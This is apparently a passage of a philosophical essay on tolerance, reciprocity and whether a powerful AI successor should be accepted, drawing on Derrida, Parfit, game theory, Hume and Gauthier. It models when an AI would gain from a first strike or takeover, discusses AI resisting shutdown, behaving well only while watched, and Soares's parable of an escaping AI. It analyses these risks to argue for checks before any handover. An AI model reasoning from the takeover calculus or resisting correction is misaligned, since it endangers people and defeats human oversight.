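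In a discussion published in 1999, Derrida accepted that his ideal of pure hospitality means risking that the guest will wreck the house or kill everyone in it. He did not recommend it as a policy. He set the single unconditional law of hospitality against the many conditional ones, the rights and duties that families, civil society and states have always attached to hospitality, and called the two "contradictory, antinomic, and inseparable". The conditional laws would stop being laws of hospitality if the unconditional one did not inspire them, but he also wrote, in an essay on cosmopolitanism, that without them the unconditional law might remain a "pious and irresponsible desire".

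A practical reason for this dependence is that a host who has given away the building, the food and the right to decide who sleeps where has nothing left to offer the next stranger. If the Potters practise unlimited hospitality towards the Sweepers, they will be unable to offer it to anyone who comes later.

Derrida's ideal is most useful as a constant challenge to needless conditions. Someone applying it would ask the Potters why they require passports from visitors and why they turn away people whose only fault is an odd smell. They could also challenge humans who refused to deal with any AI whose thinking they found unfamiliar. The condition that guests must not exterminate their hosts is much easier to justify, and Derrida's own account allows for it among the conditional laws.

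### What "self-defeating" can mean

Critics of unconditional openness often say that it defeats itself. They may mean that following the principle has results its holder would hate, or that nobody can follow it at all. A principle can have one of these faults without the other.

Popper claimed that unlimited tolerance causes tolerance to disappear, and his claim fits a captain who thinks the universe is better for having many ways of life in it. Suppose she concludes that she should never interfere with any of them, so she flies on. The Sweepers destroy the Potters and then look for another planet to clear. If nobody else stops them, the only way of life left will be theirs, and her refusal to interfere will have helped to end the variety she valued.

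This causal self-defeat depends on circumstances, since Sweepers without ships would be as harmless as a sect of forty people in a large country. It also depends on the captain's reasons. Suppose she has no view about how much variety there should be, and refuses to interfere because she thinks she has no authority over strangers. The Potters still die, which is terrible, but her principle has not defeated its own aim.

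A principle is self-defeating in practice if it gives inconsistent instructions, as majority rule did to the democrat whose fellow citizens voted for a tyrant. Whether unconditional cosmopolitanism has this fault depends on what respect for an aim requires. If respect only means not thwarting the aim oneself, the instructions are consistent, because the captain can fly on without thwarting anybody. But if it means helping minds achieve their aims, she must help the Potters survive and also help the Sweepers make sure the Potters don't, and she cannot do both.

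People who cite openness as a reason to welcome a powerful successor need something closer to the second meaning, the one that produces the contradiction.

If the captain tossed a coin, her instructions would be consistent and each people would have an equal chance of getting its way, but she would be giving a plan for extermination a fifty per cent chance of success out of fairness to the people who made it. She would also be treating respect as a share in a decision, rather than as something each aim can receive in full.

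The philosopher Derek Parfit drew a more exact distinction in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which treats moral theories and theories of rationality as giving people certain aims. A theory is indirectly self-defeating if people who *try* to achieve those aims achieve them less well overall. It is directly self-defeating if people achieve the aims less well even when they *succeed* in following the theory, meaning that each person does whichever available act best achieves the aims the theory gives her.

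Parfit gives the example of Kate, a writer whose strongest desire is that her books be good. She works so hard that she is often exhausted and miserable. But if she cared mainly about her own interests, she would work less, find the work boring, and be even worse off. The theory that each person should aim at what is best for herself is therefore indirectly self-defeating in her case. Parfit denies that this refutes the theory. It can consistently imply that Kate should go on caring more about her books than about herself, because that attitude makes her life go best.

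He supports the general point with a thought experiment about Satan. Satan knows which theory is true and cannot change that, but he makes belief in the theory have bad effects by the theory's own standards. Whichever theory is true would then be indirectly self-defeating, so being indirectly self-defeating cannot show that a theory is false.

Direct self-defeat can be more serious. Suppose two parents can each spare their own child some harm or spare the other's child a greater harm. Ordinary morality requires each to look after their own child. If both do, both children suffer the greater harm, even though both parents have successfully followed that morality. Parfit thinks a moral theory fails on its own terms when this happens to everyone who follows it, and that its adherents should revise it.

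A captain who wants as many ways of life as possible to survive is safe from this objection about the Sweepers. Parfit argues that a theory which gives everyone the same aims cannot be directly self-defeating when everyone follows it, because following it successfully means doing what best achieves those aims. A captain who follows hers successfully will stop the fleet. If she flies on because she has adopted a rule of never interfering, she has chosen a bad method, and her theory gives her a reason to drop the rule. But the love of variety that protects her from the objection also gives her a reason to thwart one of the aims that unconditional cosmopolitanism would have her respect.

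A simple rule that everyone must leave everyone else alone also passes the test. If everyone obeyed it, the Sweepers would stay at home and the Potters would live. The trouble starts when somebody breaks the rule. Parfit separates the question of what we should all ideally do from the question of what each of us should do given what others will actually do. Unconditional tolerance is a good answer to the first question but a bad answer to the second for anyone who cares how things turn out. This does not prove the rule false, but its defenders cannot justify it by describing how good things would be if everyone kept it.

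### Weighing every aim

Preference utilitarianism would give the captain an answer that excludes nobody's aims. It is the view that the best outcome is the one that satisfies preferences to the greatest extent, after allowing for how many minds have them and how strong they are. Carlsmith, in *Being nicer than Clippy*, explains its appeal to someone who dislikes the thought of imposing her own arbitrary will on the world. She can act on a compromise between everyone's wills instead. (Clippy is his name for an AI that wants to turn everything into paperclips.)

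Suppose there are a billion Potters, who each want to stay alive with a strength of 10, and a billion Sweepers, who each want the Potters gone with a strength of 1. The captain compares 10 billion units of preference for the Potters' survival with 1 billion against it, and she stops the fleet. The Sweepers' aim loses even though she gave it all the weight that its strength and numbers justify.

The answer changes when the eliminators far outnumber everyone else.

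| Number of Sweepers | Weight for the Potters' survival | Weight for ending them | What the captain should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 10 billion | 1 billion | Stop the fleet |
| 10 billion | 10 billion | 10 billion | Either |
| 50 billion | 10 billion | 50 billion | Let the fleet through, or help it |

In general, ending the Potters is better whenever the ratio of Sweepers to Potters is greater than the ratio of the strength of a Potter's preference to the strength of a Sweeper's. The Potters stand to lose their children, their plans and everything else they care about, so perhaps a Potter's preference should have a strength of 1,000. Then it takes more than a trillion Sweepers to outweigh them. But as long as the strength is finite, some number of Sweepers will be enough.

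Numbers that large would be fanciful for human beings, but less so for digital minds, which might be able to copy themselves as fast as they could obtain computers. If the Sweepers were software, they could change the verdict by running more copies of themselves, and a captain who promised to act on the total would give them a reason to do so.

Preference utilitarianism gives consistent instructions, and it is not causally self-defeating, because it does not aim to preserve variety. Its fault, if it has one, is that it would sometimes require the captain to assist in a genocide. A determined preference utilitarian can accept this. She may say that people already let many small preferences outweigh a few strong ones, as when a government clears a village to build a reservoir. But the villagers get new homes. Preference utilitarianism can never rule out killing all the members of any minority,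 because enough mild preferences for killing them would outweigh their preference to live.

Carlsmith thinks that pure preference utilitarianism fails in cases involving possible people, paperclippers and, above all, sadists. All three can arise in the captain's problem. Suppose she could replace both civilisations with a trillion new minds that wanted only to count to ten. If satisfying the preferences of minds she creates counts as a gain, she may have to do it. The same reasoning could favour filling the planets with minds that badly wanted paperclips. And if enough Sweepers enjoyed watching Potters die slowly, a slow death would count as better than a quick one.

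Some utilitarians respond by disqualifying certain preferences. John Harsanyi, an economist who defended a form of preference utilitarianism, left out antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy and malice. He argued that a person with ill will towards others remains a member of the moral community, but that the hostile part of his personality should not be counted. This would exclude the preferences of Sweepers who hated the Potters, but not obviously those of Sweepers who merely wanted the Potters' planet for its clay. An AI that dismantled people for their atoms would be like the second group.

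Carlsmith's notion of meddling preferences fits the clay-seekers better. These are preferences about what others do within a space that is properly their own, such as a body, a home or a country. If the captain gives such preferences no weight, he ignores the Sweepers' wishes about the Potters' planet but still counts their wishes about their own planet in full. The Potters are then safe however many Sweepers there are.

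One problem with ignoring meddling preferences is that somebody has to decide what belongs to whom. The rule also seems to disqualify kind meddling, such as a Potter's wish that Sweeper parents not torture their children. Carlsmith would let outsiders cross a boundary to prevent a worse violation inside it, but he admits he has no settled theory of which boundaries matter most.

The captain becomes a conditional cosmopolitan whichever preferences she disqualifies. She gives a Sweeper's pain and his plans for his own garden the same weight as a Potter's, but she gives no weight to his wish to be rid of the Potters. She can still be generous to him. Carlsmith thinks that being nice to minds with different values includes giving their preferences some weight for their own sake, and helping them on their own terms when this takes little effort. If the Sweepers would be happier in a distant orbit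 where they never had to see a Potter, and the captain could easily tow them there, she would have a reason to offer.

### Honouring tolerance without promoting it

The captain can still refuse to add anything up. The philosopher Philip Pettit distinguishes promoting a value, or bringing about as much of it as possible, from honouring it, or respecting it in one's own conduct whether or not that produces more of it overall. Someone who promotes peace might fight one war to prevent two others. An absolute pacifist honours peace by never fighting, even when his refusal will lead to more fighting by others.

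Most people honour some values in this way. Carlsmith discusses a human who wakes up among peaceful aliens that spend all their resources on paperclips. The human prefers joy and beauty, and is powerful enough to take over and produce more of both. Carlsmith thinks the human should mostly leave the aliens alone. Doing so would honour their freedom to use what is theirs, rather than promoting the best use of it. An unconditionally tolerant captain extends this attitude to the Sweepers, with no exception for defending third parties.

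Her position is consistent, because she can always obey a rule against coercion by doing nothing. The objection that her tolerance leads to less tolerance in the universe also fails, because she never aimed to maximise tolerance. She can even condemn the Sweepers for breaking the rule she keeps, just as a pacifist can condemn murderers while refusing to shoot them.

She can still warn the Potters, plead with the Sweepers, refuse them supplies and carry as many Potters as possible to safety. None of this coerces anyone, but it does frustrate the Sweepers, who want there to be no Potters anywhere. If her rule forbade frustrating any mind's aims, she could not rescue a single Potter, and the Potters would break the rule by staying alive. For people to be able to keep her rule, it must forbid coercing minds without requiring respect for everything they want.

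The Potters suffer most from the captain's rule. A pacifist who lets a robber kill him bears the consequences of his principle himself, whereas the consequences of hers fall on people who have not agreed to it. Her rule would be even harder to defend if the Potters had hired her to guard them. She must also decide whom the rule binds. If it binds everyone, the Potters may not fight for their own lives, which few people would accept. If it is a personal vow, she can keep it with a clear conscience, but she cannot tell the Potters to disarm, nor can she criticise another captain for helping them.

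A cosmopolitan may still admire the Sweepers, just as a zoologist can love tigers but keep them away from children. She can consistently be glad that an animal exists and hope that its next hunt fails. She could likewise value an alien mind that would destroy everything else she valued, but she could not also want it to succeed unless she was prepared to give up the rest.

A vow against coercion, like tolerance in general, gives the captain no reason to create the Sweepers or put them in charge. Pacifists who will not fire a gun generally also refuse to make guns. The captain has a further reason to be cautious, because she already knows that if the Sweepers attacked, she could not use force to stop them without breaking her vow.

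## Enforcing reciprocity when one party could win outright

The captain in the previous section could protect the Potters because her ship was strong enough to stop an attack. Reciprocity among humans usually depends on this kind of strength, because people who break a truce expect someone to retaliate. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, gives a rough idea of how likely retaliation must be for a truce to hold. It also explains why a party that might win with its first attack is so hard to deter.

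### How conditional cooperation sustains itself

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. Here, cooperating can stand for leaving the other player alone, and defecting for taking what belongs to him. If both cooperate, each receives R = 3. If both defect, each receives P = 1. If only one defects, he receives T = 5 and the other receives S = 0. Whatever the other does, each player does better by defecting, so two selfish players who meet only once end up with 1 each when they could have had 3.

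The political scientist Robert Axelrod and the biologist William Hamilton argued in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1981) that selfish players can escape this result if they are likely enough to meet again. Their best-known strategy, tit-for-tat, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Axelrod had invited game theorists to submit strategies to a computer tournament with 200-round matches, and tit-for-tat won. García and Traulsen (2025) point out in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* that tit-for-tat never defects more often than its opponent, so it cannot outscore its opponent in any single match. It does well overall because it and other cooperative strategies keep cooperating with each other.

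Suppose that after every round there is a 0.9 chance of another, so a match lasts ten rounds on average. Two players who both use tit-for-tat (reciprocators) each expect 3 points a round, or 30 in total. A player who always defects against a reciprocator gets 5 points in the first round and 1 in each later round, of which there are nine on average, for an expected total of 14. Permanent defection therefore scores lower than reciprocating, and with these payoffs it does so whenever the chance of another round is above (T − R)/(T − P), which is 0.5.

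Cooperation also depends on nobody knowing which round will be the last. García and van Veelen (2018), in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, explain that if both players know, they will defect in the last round, because no retaliation can follow. They then have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the beginning. A party that can win outright knows which round will be the last because it can decide when to end the game.

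### How unconditional cooperators let defectors in

Unconditional cooperators, who cooperate whatever anyone does to them, behave just like reciprocators until somebody defects. When the two play each other, each earns 30 points. In evolutionary models, a strategy spreads if it earns more than the average, and when two strategies earn the same, their numbers drift by chance. A population of reciprocators can therefore fill up with unconditional cooperators without anyone noticing.

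A lone defector in this population earns 14 points from each reciprocator but 50 from each unconditional cooperator, who lets him take 5 points in every round. If *z* is the share of unconditional cooperators, he averages 14 + 36*z*. Everyone else still earns about 30, so he does better than they do when *z* is greater than 4/9, or about 44%. *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Toupo, Rand and Strogatz, 2015) uses the same payoffs for matches that never end, and its equations give a threshold of one half. The threshold is slightly lower in the shorter matches because the 5 points a defector takes from a reciprocator in the first round make up more of his score.

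Mistakes speed up the drift. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* describes how one accidental defection can set off "long and costly vendettas" between two tit-for-tat players. Unconditional cooperators keep cooperating after a mistake, so they earn more. Reciprocators also have to keep track of what others do. When Toupo and colleagues subtracted a small amount from reciprocators' earnings to account for this, defectors eventually took over. When they also let players switch strategies at random, some populations cycled from defection to reciprocity to unconditional cooperation and back to defection.

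This gives Popper's prediction a mechanism and a limit. A captain who has vowed never to use force is fairly safe in a galaxy where most other captains would fight, because raiders will usually meet one of the others. Her vow becomes dangerous when enough captains have taken it. A society could face the same danger if it has gone so long without serious enemies that few of its members remember why anyone resisted them.

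The 44% figure depends on a model with only three strategies. García and Traulsen warn that using just these three makes cooperation look easier than it is, and they recommend checking the results against a larger set. But a larger set does not remove the difficulty. According to García and van Veelen, no strategy in the repeated prisoner's dilemma can resist every indirect invasion, in which harmless newcomers make it possible for harmful ones to spread.

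### A first strike that might succeed

Reciprocators fail for a different reason when they are willing to retaliate but may be unable to. The following model illustrates this with assumed numbers, not estimates of any real system's behaviour.

Suppose an AI system and humanity play the repeated game, and the AI cares only about its own total. If it defects, its first strike has probability *k* of ending all resistance, which would let it earn 5 in every later round. If the strike fails, humans defect against it for the rest of the match. Defecting therefore earns the AI 50 with probability *k* and 14 otherwise, or 14 + 36*k* on average.

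| Chance *k* that the first strike ends resistance | Expected total from attacking | Expected total from cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14 | 30 |
| 10% | 17.6 | 30 |
| 44.4% | 30 | 30 |
| 60% | 35.6 | 30 |
| 100% | 50 | 30 |

The chance that there is another round and that humans can still respond in it is 0.9(1 − *k*). Cooperation is worthwhile only while this is at least 0.5, so *k* can be at most 4/9, or about 44%. This matches the share of unconditional cooperators that lets defectors in, because both numbers measure the chance that a defection goes unanswered, and an attacker gains the same whether the victim will not resist or cannot.

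Even 44% is optimistic, because it assumes that humans never forgive a failed attack, and tit-for-tat does forgive. If the AI tried once, failed, and cooperated in the next round while humans punished it, both sides would cooperate again from the round after that. The AI would earn 5 + 0 + (0.81 × 30) = 29.3 points, only slightly less than the 30 it would have earned by cooperating throughout. Against tit-for-tat, attacking therefore pays once *k* exceeds about 3.4%. Deterring a takeover requires a lasting response, but a lasting response is a very bad way to deal with accidents. Human courts ease this conflict by finding out whether the harm was deliberate, but that takes time and the court has to survive the attack.

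The result also depends on how much the winner gains. In the model, the winner gets 5 points a round, but a victor who has destroyed its partners has nobody left to exploit or trade with. If victory were worth less than about 2.8 points a round, the AI would do better to cooperate even if it were certain to win.

### Whether trade could keep the peace

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes using the value of trade in this way. The paper is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that is at least as capable as humans and can pursue long-term plans independently. Under present law, such a system would be a company's property. If its goals only partly matched the company's, the company would want to switch it off or reprogram it, and the system would have a strong reason to resist. Each side would do best by disabling the other first, although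 both would be better off at peace.

They argue that several obvious remedies fail. Threatening the AI with punishment adds little, because it already expects to be shut down. Humans could grant it a right not to be shut down, but could not credibly promise to respect that right as AI systems grew more capable. An agreement not to destroy each other would also fail, because a side that had been destroyed could not sue the other for breaking it.

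Salib and Goldstein would instead give AI systems the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for injuries, as corporations already can. An AI might trade a cure for a disease in return for computing power to use as it liked. Each bargain would be small enough for a court to enforce, and the prospect of many more would make each side more valuable to the other alive than dead.

The proposal depends heavily on whether humans would still have something worth buying. Salib and Goldstein argue that even if AI systems were better than people at every task, people might keep a comparative advantage in some of them. An architect who types faster than her assistant still gains by leaving the typing to him, because her time is worth more when she spends it on design. But this argument shows only that trading with the assistant is better than ignoring him. If his desk occupied half the office,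 she might do better to let him go and use the space. Humans occupy a lot of land and use a lot of energy, and a system that could take both at little risk would compare their value with that of human labour. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that the proposed rights might not prevent catastrophic conflict.

Successful trade could also make a takeover more likely to succeed by leaving AI systems with more property. A post on the blog No Set Gauge raises this problem for liberal societies in general. A fully liberal society may bring about its own end if free competition lets some people accumulate enough power to violate everyone else's boundaries. In the model, *k* can rise past the threshold without the AI breaking any rules.

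### Checking before handing over power

People who want to apply the reciprocity condition to a successor that might win outright therefore have to do so before they give it the means to win. Its past conduct is weaker evidence than it looks, because the purely selfish AI in the table cooperates when *k* is 10% and attacks when *k* is 60%. Ten years of good behaviour at 10% would fit this AI just as well as one that would never attack anybody. A government that hands over its factories, then its power stations and then its weapons may find each stage reassuring and still learn very little about how the AI will act at the last stage.

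The government could try to keep *k* low by never giving one system all three, or by retaining the ability to cut the system's power. Either precaution would make good conduct worthwhile for a system that valued only its own gains. A full transfer of control removes both precautions, so people must decide whether to make it based on what they know about the successor's aims.

A simple rule for that decision is to accept the successor only if the expected gain is positive. Let *B* be the benefit if the successor proves tolerant, *L* the loss if it erases everyone else, and *p* the chance that it does, with *B* and *L* both measured relative to refusing. The expected gain from accepting is (1 − *p*)*B* − *pL*, which is positive only if *p* is below *B*/(*B* + *L*).

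Suppose an AI offers to end disease and poverty in return for control of the world's infrastructure. The people deciding assign a value of 5 to that benefit and 95 to everything else that could be erased, so they should accept only if the chance of erasure is below 5%. If their best estimate is 10%, the expected value of accepting is (0.9 × 5) − (0.1 × 95) = −5, and they should refuse.

Reasonable people could disagree about every number in this calculation. A patient who will soon die without the cure may rate the benefit far higher than her healthy neighbour does. Someone who counts every future generation may rate the loss so high that almost no risk is acceptable, but the same reasoning would probably require him to refuse power to any human government too. The rule also leaves out the option of waiting. If ten more years of research could cut the risk from 10% to 1%, waiting might be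 better than accepting now or refusing for ever.

### The danger of acting on fear

The calculation leaves out what anyone has done. If a government used it to decide which movements to tolerate, it could ban a small sect that had only a 6% chance of one day seizing power. The more terrible the imagined loss, the less evidence the government would need. Terrible losses are easy to imagine, so the rule would let the government suppress almost anyone it feared.

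A close parallel in international relations is preventive war, in which a state attacks because it expects a rival to become stronger. This differs from a pre-emptive strike, which responds to an attack that is about to happen. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies a standard model to AI, in which each side compares a guaranteed share of some resources with its chance of winning all of them in a war, minus what it would lose by fighting.

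Suppose, again with assumed numbers, that 100 units are at stake, that each side would lose 10 by fighting, and that humans have a 70% chance of winning today. Fighting is worth 60 to them and 20 to the AI, so both sides should prefer any deal that gives humans between 60 and 80. Now suppose that in a year the humans' chance will have fallen to 20%. The AI will then reject any deal that leaves them more than 30. It can promise today to let them keep 60, but it will have no reason to keep the promise once it is stronger. Humans who expect this may decide to fight at once, even against an AI that would have kept its word.

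Goldstein suggests capping increases in AI capabilities, which would address the cause of the problem because neither side would have to fear a future shift in power. He also recommends better measurement of what AI systems can do, because two sides that disagree about who would win are less likely to reach a deal. A feared party can sometimes help by limiting what it can do. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider whether rival states might take extreme preventive action against the United States because they feared its AI. They suggest that the United States could lower this risk by demonstrating that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival. An AI system might similarly reassure humans by accepting inspection or limits on its hardware, provided that they could tell real restraint from pretense.

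The decision rule is much less dangerous if people use it only to decide whether to grant power that nobody has a claim to. A board can justly turn down a candidate for chief executive because of a 10% chance that he is a crook, but a court could not justly jail him on the same evidence. Depriving an existing party of its liberty requires something closer to Rawls's test of reasonable danger. Rawls's hope that freedom will convert the intolerant is a further reason to be patient when there is time, though there may not be much if a party's strength is growing quickly.

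### Whether refusing to create is intolerance

Refusing to build an AI is not intolerant towards the AI, since its mind does not yet exist, but it can be intolerant towards other people. If a state forbids a laboratory to build the system, it coerces the engineers and has to justify this to them. The best justification would be that the system endangers others, which would make the ban an ordinary liberal kind of second-order intolerance. A ban based only on distaste for strange minds would lack that justification.

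An enthusiast for succession has a cleverer objection, that humans who decline to create alien minds seem intolerant by the argument's own standard. Under step 3, a successor is intolerant if it prevents other ways of life from arising, and these humans do the same.

The objection succeeds against some refusals. If humans claimed every planet within reach and made sure that only humans could ever live there, they would be doing much the same as the asteroid-eating AI of the earlier section. The intolerant successor is objectionable because it leaves no room for anyone else's choice. A temporary or limited refusal, such as a laboratory declining to build one system, still leaves others free to create minds elsewhere or later.

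Deleting an AI that has moral standing, meaning that its interests count for their own sake, is an interference like any other. Carlsmith reports that Yudkowsky's main advice about AI systems with moral standing and different values was not to create them until we are much readier. Carlsmith agrees, but worries that people may create them anyway and that we will need a better plan. He thinks AI systems already living among us should plausibly have some influence over the future, as long as they are peaceful. He argues that if we exclude them only because their values differ from ours, the same reason could exclude many humans.

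Fear could still justify some measures against an existing system, but people would have to choose the mildest that worked. They might deny it access to weapons, limit its contact with the outside world, or pause it and keep a copy that they could restart later. Permanent deletion would need much stronger grounds. Pleading self-defence would also be awkward for the creators because, as Carlsmith notes, in the usual story of AI risk humans build the dangerous systems themselves, without enough care and not always for admirable reasons. Someone who carelessly starts a fight may be entitled to protect himself, but he owes his opponent more consideration than someone attacked in the street owes the attacker.

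It would therefore be best to discover an intolerant aim before creating the mind that has it. But developers may have to build a system to learn how it behaves. If so, they often have to choose between building it under strict limits, with obligations towards it if it turns out to have moral standing, and not finding out. If they do build it, they can still test it before handing over power.

### Hume and Gauthier on unequal power

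Deterrence stops working when one side is too strong for the other to threaten. Goldstein limits his model to AI systems of roughly human-level power, because strategic models do not apply when one side is vastly more powerful, as when people step on ant-hills. Carlsmith likewise notes that the practical benefits of liberal norms often depend on comparable power. This leaves the moral question of whether a party with nothing to fear from others still owes them anything.

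David Hume thought a party that could win outright would owe the weaker party kindness but not justice. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he treated justice, by which he mainly meant respect for property and promises, as a set of rules that people follow because everyone benefits from them. He imagined rational creatures living among humans but so weak in body and mind that they could never make us feel their resentment. He concluded that the laws of humanity would require us to treat them gently, but they could have no property or rights against us. Hume thought this was plainly our relation to animals. He added that Europeans had been tempted to think themselves similarly superior to the native peoples of America, and had thrown off all restraints of justice, and even of humanity, in dealing with them.

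David Gauthier reached a harsher conclusion in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He conceded that when one party is so strong that it gains most by coercing the other, his theory gives it no reason to hold back. The theory derives morality from the constraints that rational, self-interested people would accept for their mutual benefit. Gauthier thought such people had good reason to become "constrained maximizers", who keep agreements with others of the same disposition even when they could gain by cheating. Since people can partly see one another's dispositions, an honest person gets offers of cooperation that a cheat does not. An AI whose motives humans could read would have the same reason to become trustworthy before a handover, but that reason would no longer hold if the AI later became strong enough to gain most by coercion. Gauthier also accepted that animals and people with severe congenital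 disabilities fall outside a morality based on mutual benefit.

The obvious objection is that these theories leave the weak unprotected when they most need protection. A newborn baby can neither retaliate nor keep a bargain, yet hardly anyone thinks that torturing one is merely unkind. If anything, the baby's helplessness makes the act worse. Hume can say that the torturer violates the laws of humanity, but on his account the baby has no claim of its own, and its safety depends on how the stronger party feels about it. Most people feel compassion for babies, but an AI successor might feel none for humans.

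This objection seems decisive against treating mutual advantage as the whole of justice. A successor that wiped out humanity would wrong its victims even if they had nothing to offer it and no way to resist. The same principle applies to AI systems while they are the weaker party. Humans who control a system's servers and can delete it at will also have nothing to fear from its resentment. They cannot treat it as Hume would allow and then demand justice from its successors.

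The reciprocity condition needs careful wording here. A successor that humans could not stop might argue that they were only enduring it, in Cohen's sense, and that it therefore owed them no tolerance. This argument fails if the condition requires only that a party would leave others alone if it had the choice, as Forst's account allows. Powerless humans meet that condition if they would let a peaceful successor live as it pleased.

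## Which AI successors would fail the condition

Yudkowsky and Soares expect almost any superintelligent AI built on the present course to wipe out humanity and leave no room for anyone else. If they are right, the reciprocity condition excludes nearly every successor that people are likely to create soon. Otherwise, it may exclude only a few, and people who would welcome a successor could accept the condition without giving up much.

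### The cosmic paradox of tolerance

Yudkowsky and Soares argue on the If Anyone Builds It site that cosmopolitans, who respect values very different from their own, still have reason to dread most of the goals a superintelligent AI might have. They admit that this sounds almost like a contradiction, but their reason is that most possible minds do not themselves endorse cosmopolitanism. A superintelligence that did not endorse it would probably want so many resources that no other civilisation could exist in its region of the universe. The first such system to gain control would have too big a lead for anyone to stop it. People who hope for a diverse and strange future therefore cannot hand control to a mind that would "dominate and homogenize the universe", which Yudkowsky and Soares call "something like a cosmic paradox of tolerance".

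Their paradox is a prediction, like Popper's, but it does not require anyone to preach intolerance. The AI could have no opinion about other civilisations and just need their planets. The damage would also be harder to undo. West Germany held free elections just over four years after Hitler's death, but in a region with only one mind, nobody would be left to restore the others.

Soares illustrates the argument with a parable he wrote in 2023. An engineer hopes that an AI's values will be complex, because he values complexity himself. The AI escapes, burns every human and the rest of the biosphere for fuel, and dismantles other stars, including some with young alien civilisations. It then fills galaxies with puppet shows that satisfy drives it picked up in training. The shows are very complex, with no two speeches alike, but nobody is watching. The AI never had feelings, and it took itself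 apart long ago.

The AI in the parable has two separate faults. It kills everyone, which would be just as intolerant even if the puppets were conscious and happy. It also creates nothing of value, which would be regrettable but would threaten nobody if it had confined its theatre to one unused asteroid.

Yudkowsky and Soares would still accept some non-cosmopolitan minds in a diverse civilisation of the distant future, as long as it kept guardrails. Suppose a federation of a thousand worlds gives one world to a mind that only wants to arrange stones in spirals. The mind may use every stone there, but the federation keeps control of the warships and does not let it buy up other worlds' moons.

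The spiral-maker might take all thousand worlds if nobody could stop it. If so, it fails even reciprocity of conduct, which covers what a party would do without opposition. Yudkowsky and Soares would still let it live there and might be glad of it. They require a mind to be willing to leave others alone before it is given power, but not before it is tolerated. This is closer to Rawls's treatment of the intolerant sect than to step 1 of the argument, that tolerance is owed only to those who return it.

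The claim about most possible minds proves less than it seems, because developers do not choose a mind at random. Most possible strings of letters are gibberish, but most library books are readable because people wrote them to be read. AI companies likewise train their systems on human writing and reward considerate answers. But training rewards behaviour, and many different aims can produce the same behaviour while a system is being watched. The puppet shows in the parable are a distorted product of training, not a random goal. Counting possible minds therefore does not answer the important question of which aims training tends to produce.

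A mind can also be indifferent to variety without wanting to use all available matter. A mind that only wanted to keep a particular lighthouse lit would need very little. It might still disarm everyone else to protect the lighthouse, so modest aims reduce the danger but don't remove it.

Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* disputes that one AI could impose its values on a whole region of the universe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a single agent with that much power a "singleton". The essay argues that no mind or government has ever been fully unified. A vast AI would need specialised parts, and these would compete for resources even if they agreed on ultimate values. Once the AI had no enemies, its parts would have little reason to stay together. It would also change the world until its values no longer fit, as the essay argues has happened to the American idea of liberty. Researchers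 searched for about twenty years without finding a design that would provably keep its values, and the essay suggests that mathematical limits on what a system can prove about itself may make this impossible.

These are good reasons to doubt that any value system could rule for a billion years, but much weaker reasons to expect humanity to survive. An AI would need to hold together only until it had disposed of its rivals, just as an army can conquer a country without proof that it will never split. Palladium expects the new forms of life to follow "the law of the jungle", and concedes that the future may be incompatible with natural humanity. Several warring successors might have to make truces with each other, which would bring back some reciprocity, but those truces would not necessarily include humans.

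### Law-abiding lovers of paperclips

Carlsmith thinks people often confuse two worries when they say that an AI might have the wrong values. One is that AI systems will kill people, steal their property and overthrow their governments. The other is that AI systems will gain power and steer civilisation towards a future worth almost nothing. Our existing norms treat these very differently. You may kill five people who break into your house to kill you, if you have to, but you may not run over five people standing in the road as you rush to hospital, even to save your life.

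To examine the second worry alone, he imagines a human sect that arose in the 1960s. Its members are kind, cooperative and scrupulously law-abiding, but they most want to spend their own money on making paperclips. They keep neat stacks of boxes in their gardens, and the richer ones own warehouses. Their neighbor Alicia listens to noise music, and another neighbor, Maria, collects stamps. A liberal leaves the paperclip lovers alone unless they break laws or hurt anyone, and hopes for the same in return.

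The example becomes harder when the sect gains power. Carlsmith supposes that its members are cleverer, more productive and better organised than everyone else. They make the whole society richer and healthier, and they come to own most of its capital and dominate its politics by honest means.

This could happen without making anybody poorer. Suppose the sect starts with 1% of the world's wealth, and its wealth grows by 10% a year while everyone else's grows by 2%. The sect would own half of all wealth after 61 years and 99% after 122, when everyone else would be about eleven times as rich as at the start.

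Carlsmith stipulates that the sect will never turn on its neighbours. The neighbours go on pursuing their own interests in secure "backyards" that are enormous by present standards, but most of the universe's resources become paperclips. He calls this a "catastrophic waste of potential", citing an estimate of about twenty billion reachable galaxies. But he thinks it is very different from killing everyone and taking their things, because distant galaxies do not belong to us in any meaningful sense. Competing for them is like racing another country to settle uninhabited land.

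An AI that kills and takes things by force therefore violates liberal norms, but those norms give little reason to object to one that lawfully acquires most of the galaxies. Carlsmith would still compete with the paperclip lovers on behalf of joy, beauty and love. He denies that their taste for paperclips would justify the kind of violence that people may use against invaders. Anyone who attacked them to save the galaxies from paperclips would be the aggressor.

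His distinction is convincing, but the example relies on a guarantee that real people would not have. Once the sect controlled nearly all the wealth and most of the votes, its neighbours' safety would depend on its continued good will. The sect would be far past the takeover threshold discussed in the previous section. It might also use its majority to shrink the backyards legally, so its neighbours would need constitutional protection that a majority could not remove.

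A liberal society could also act before the sect became dominant. Carlsmith asks, but does not answer, whether a government may tax rich paperclip lovers to help the many poor people who would rather make staples. Such a tax would be based on the sect's wealth rather than its intolerance, and if it applied to all great fortunes, the paperclip lovers could not reasonably complain of persecution.

### Sorting successors by conduct

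The strangeness of an AI's goals is a poor guide to how it will treat others, so it makes more sense to sort successors by how they would use their power. Carlsmith points out that even a utilitarian with enough power would in theory kill everyone, because human bodies are an inefficient way to turn matter into pleasure. An AI devoted to happiness could therefore be deadly, and one devoted to paperclips could still treat others very well.

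| Successor | What it does with its power | Reciprocity of conduct | Reciprocity of principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exterminator | Kills everyone else and takes what they had | Fails | Nearly always fails |
| Warden | Spares existing people but stops them from starting new ways of life | Fails | Fails |
| Tycoon | Outcompetes everyone lawfully | Passes if others keep enough to live in their own way | Could pass or fail |
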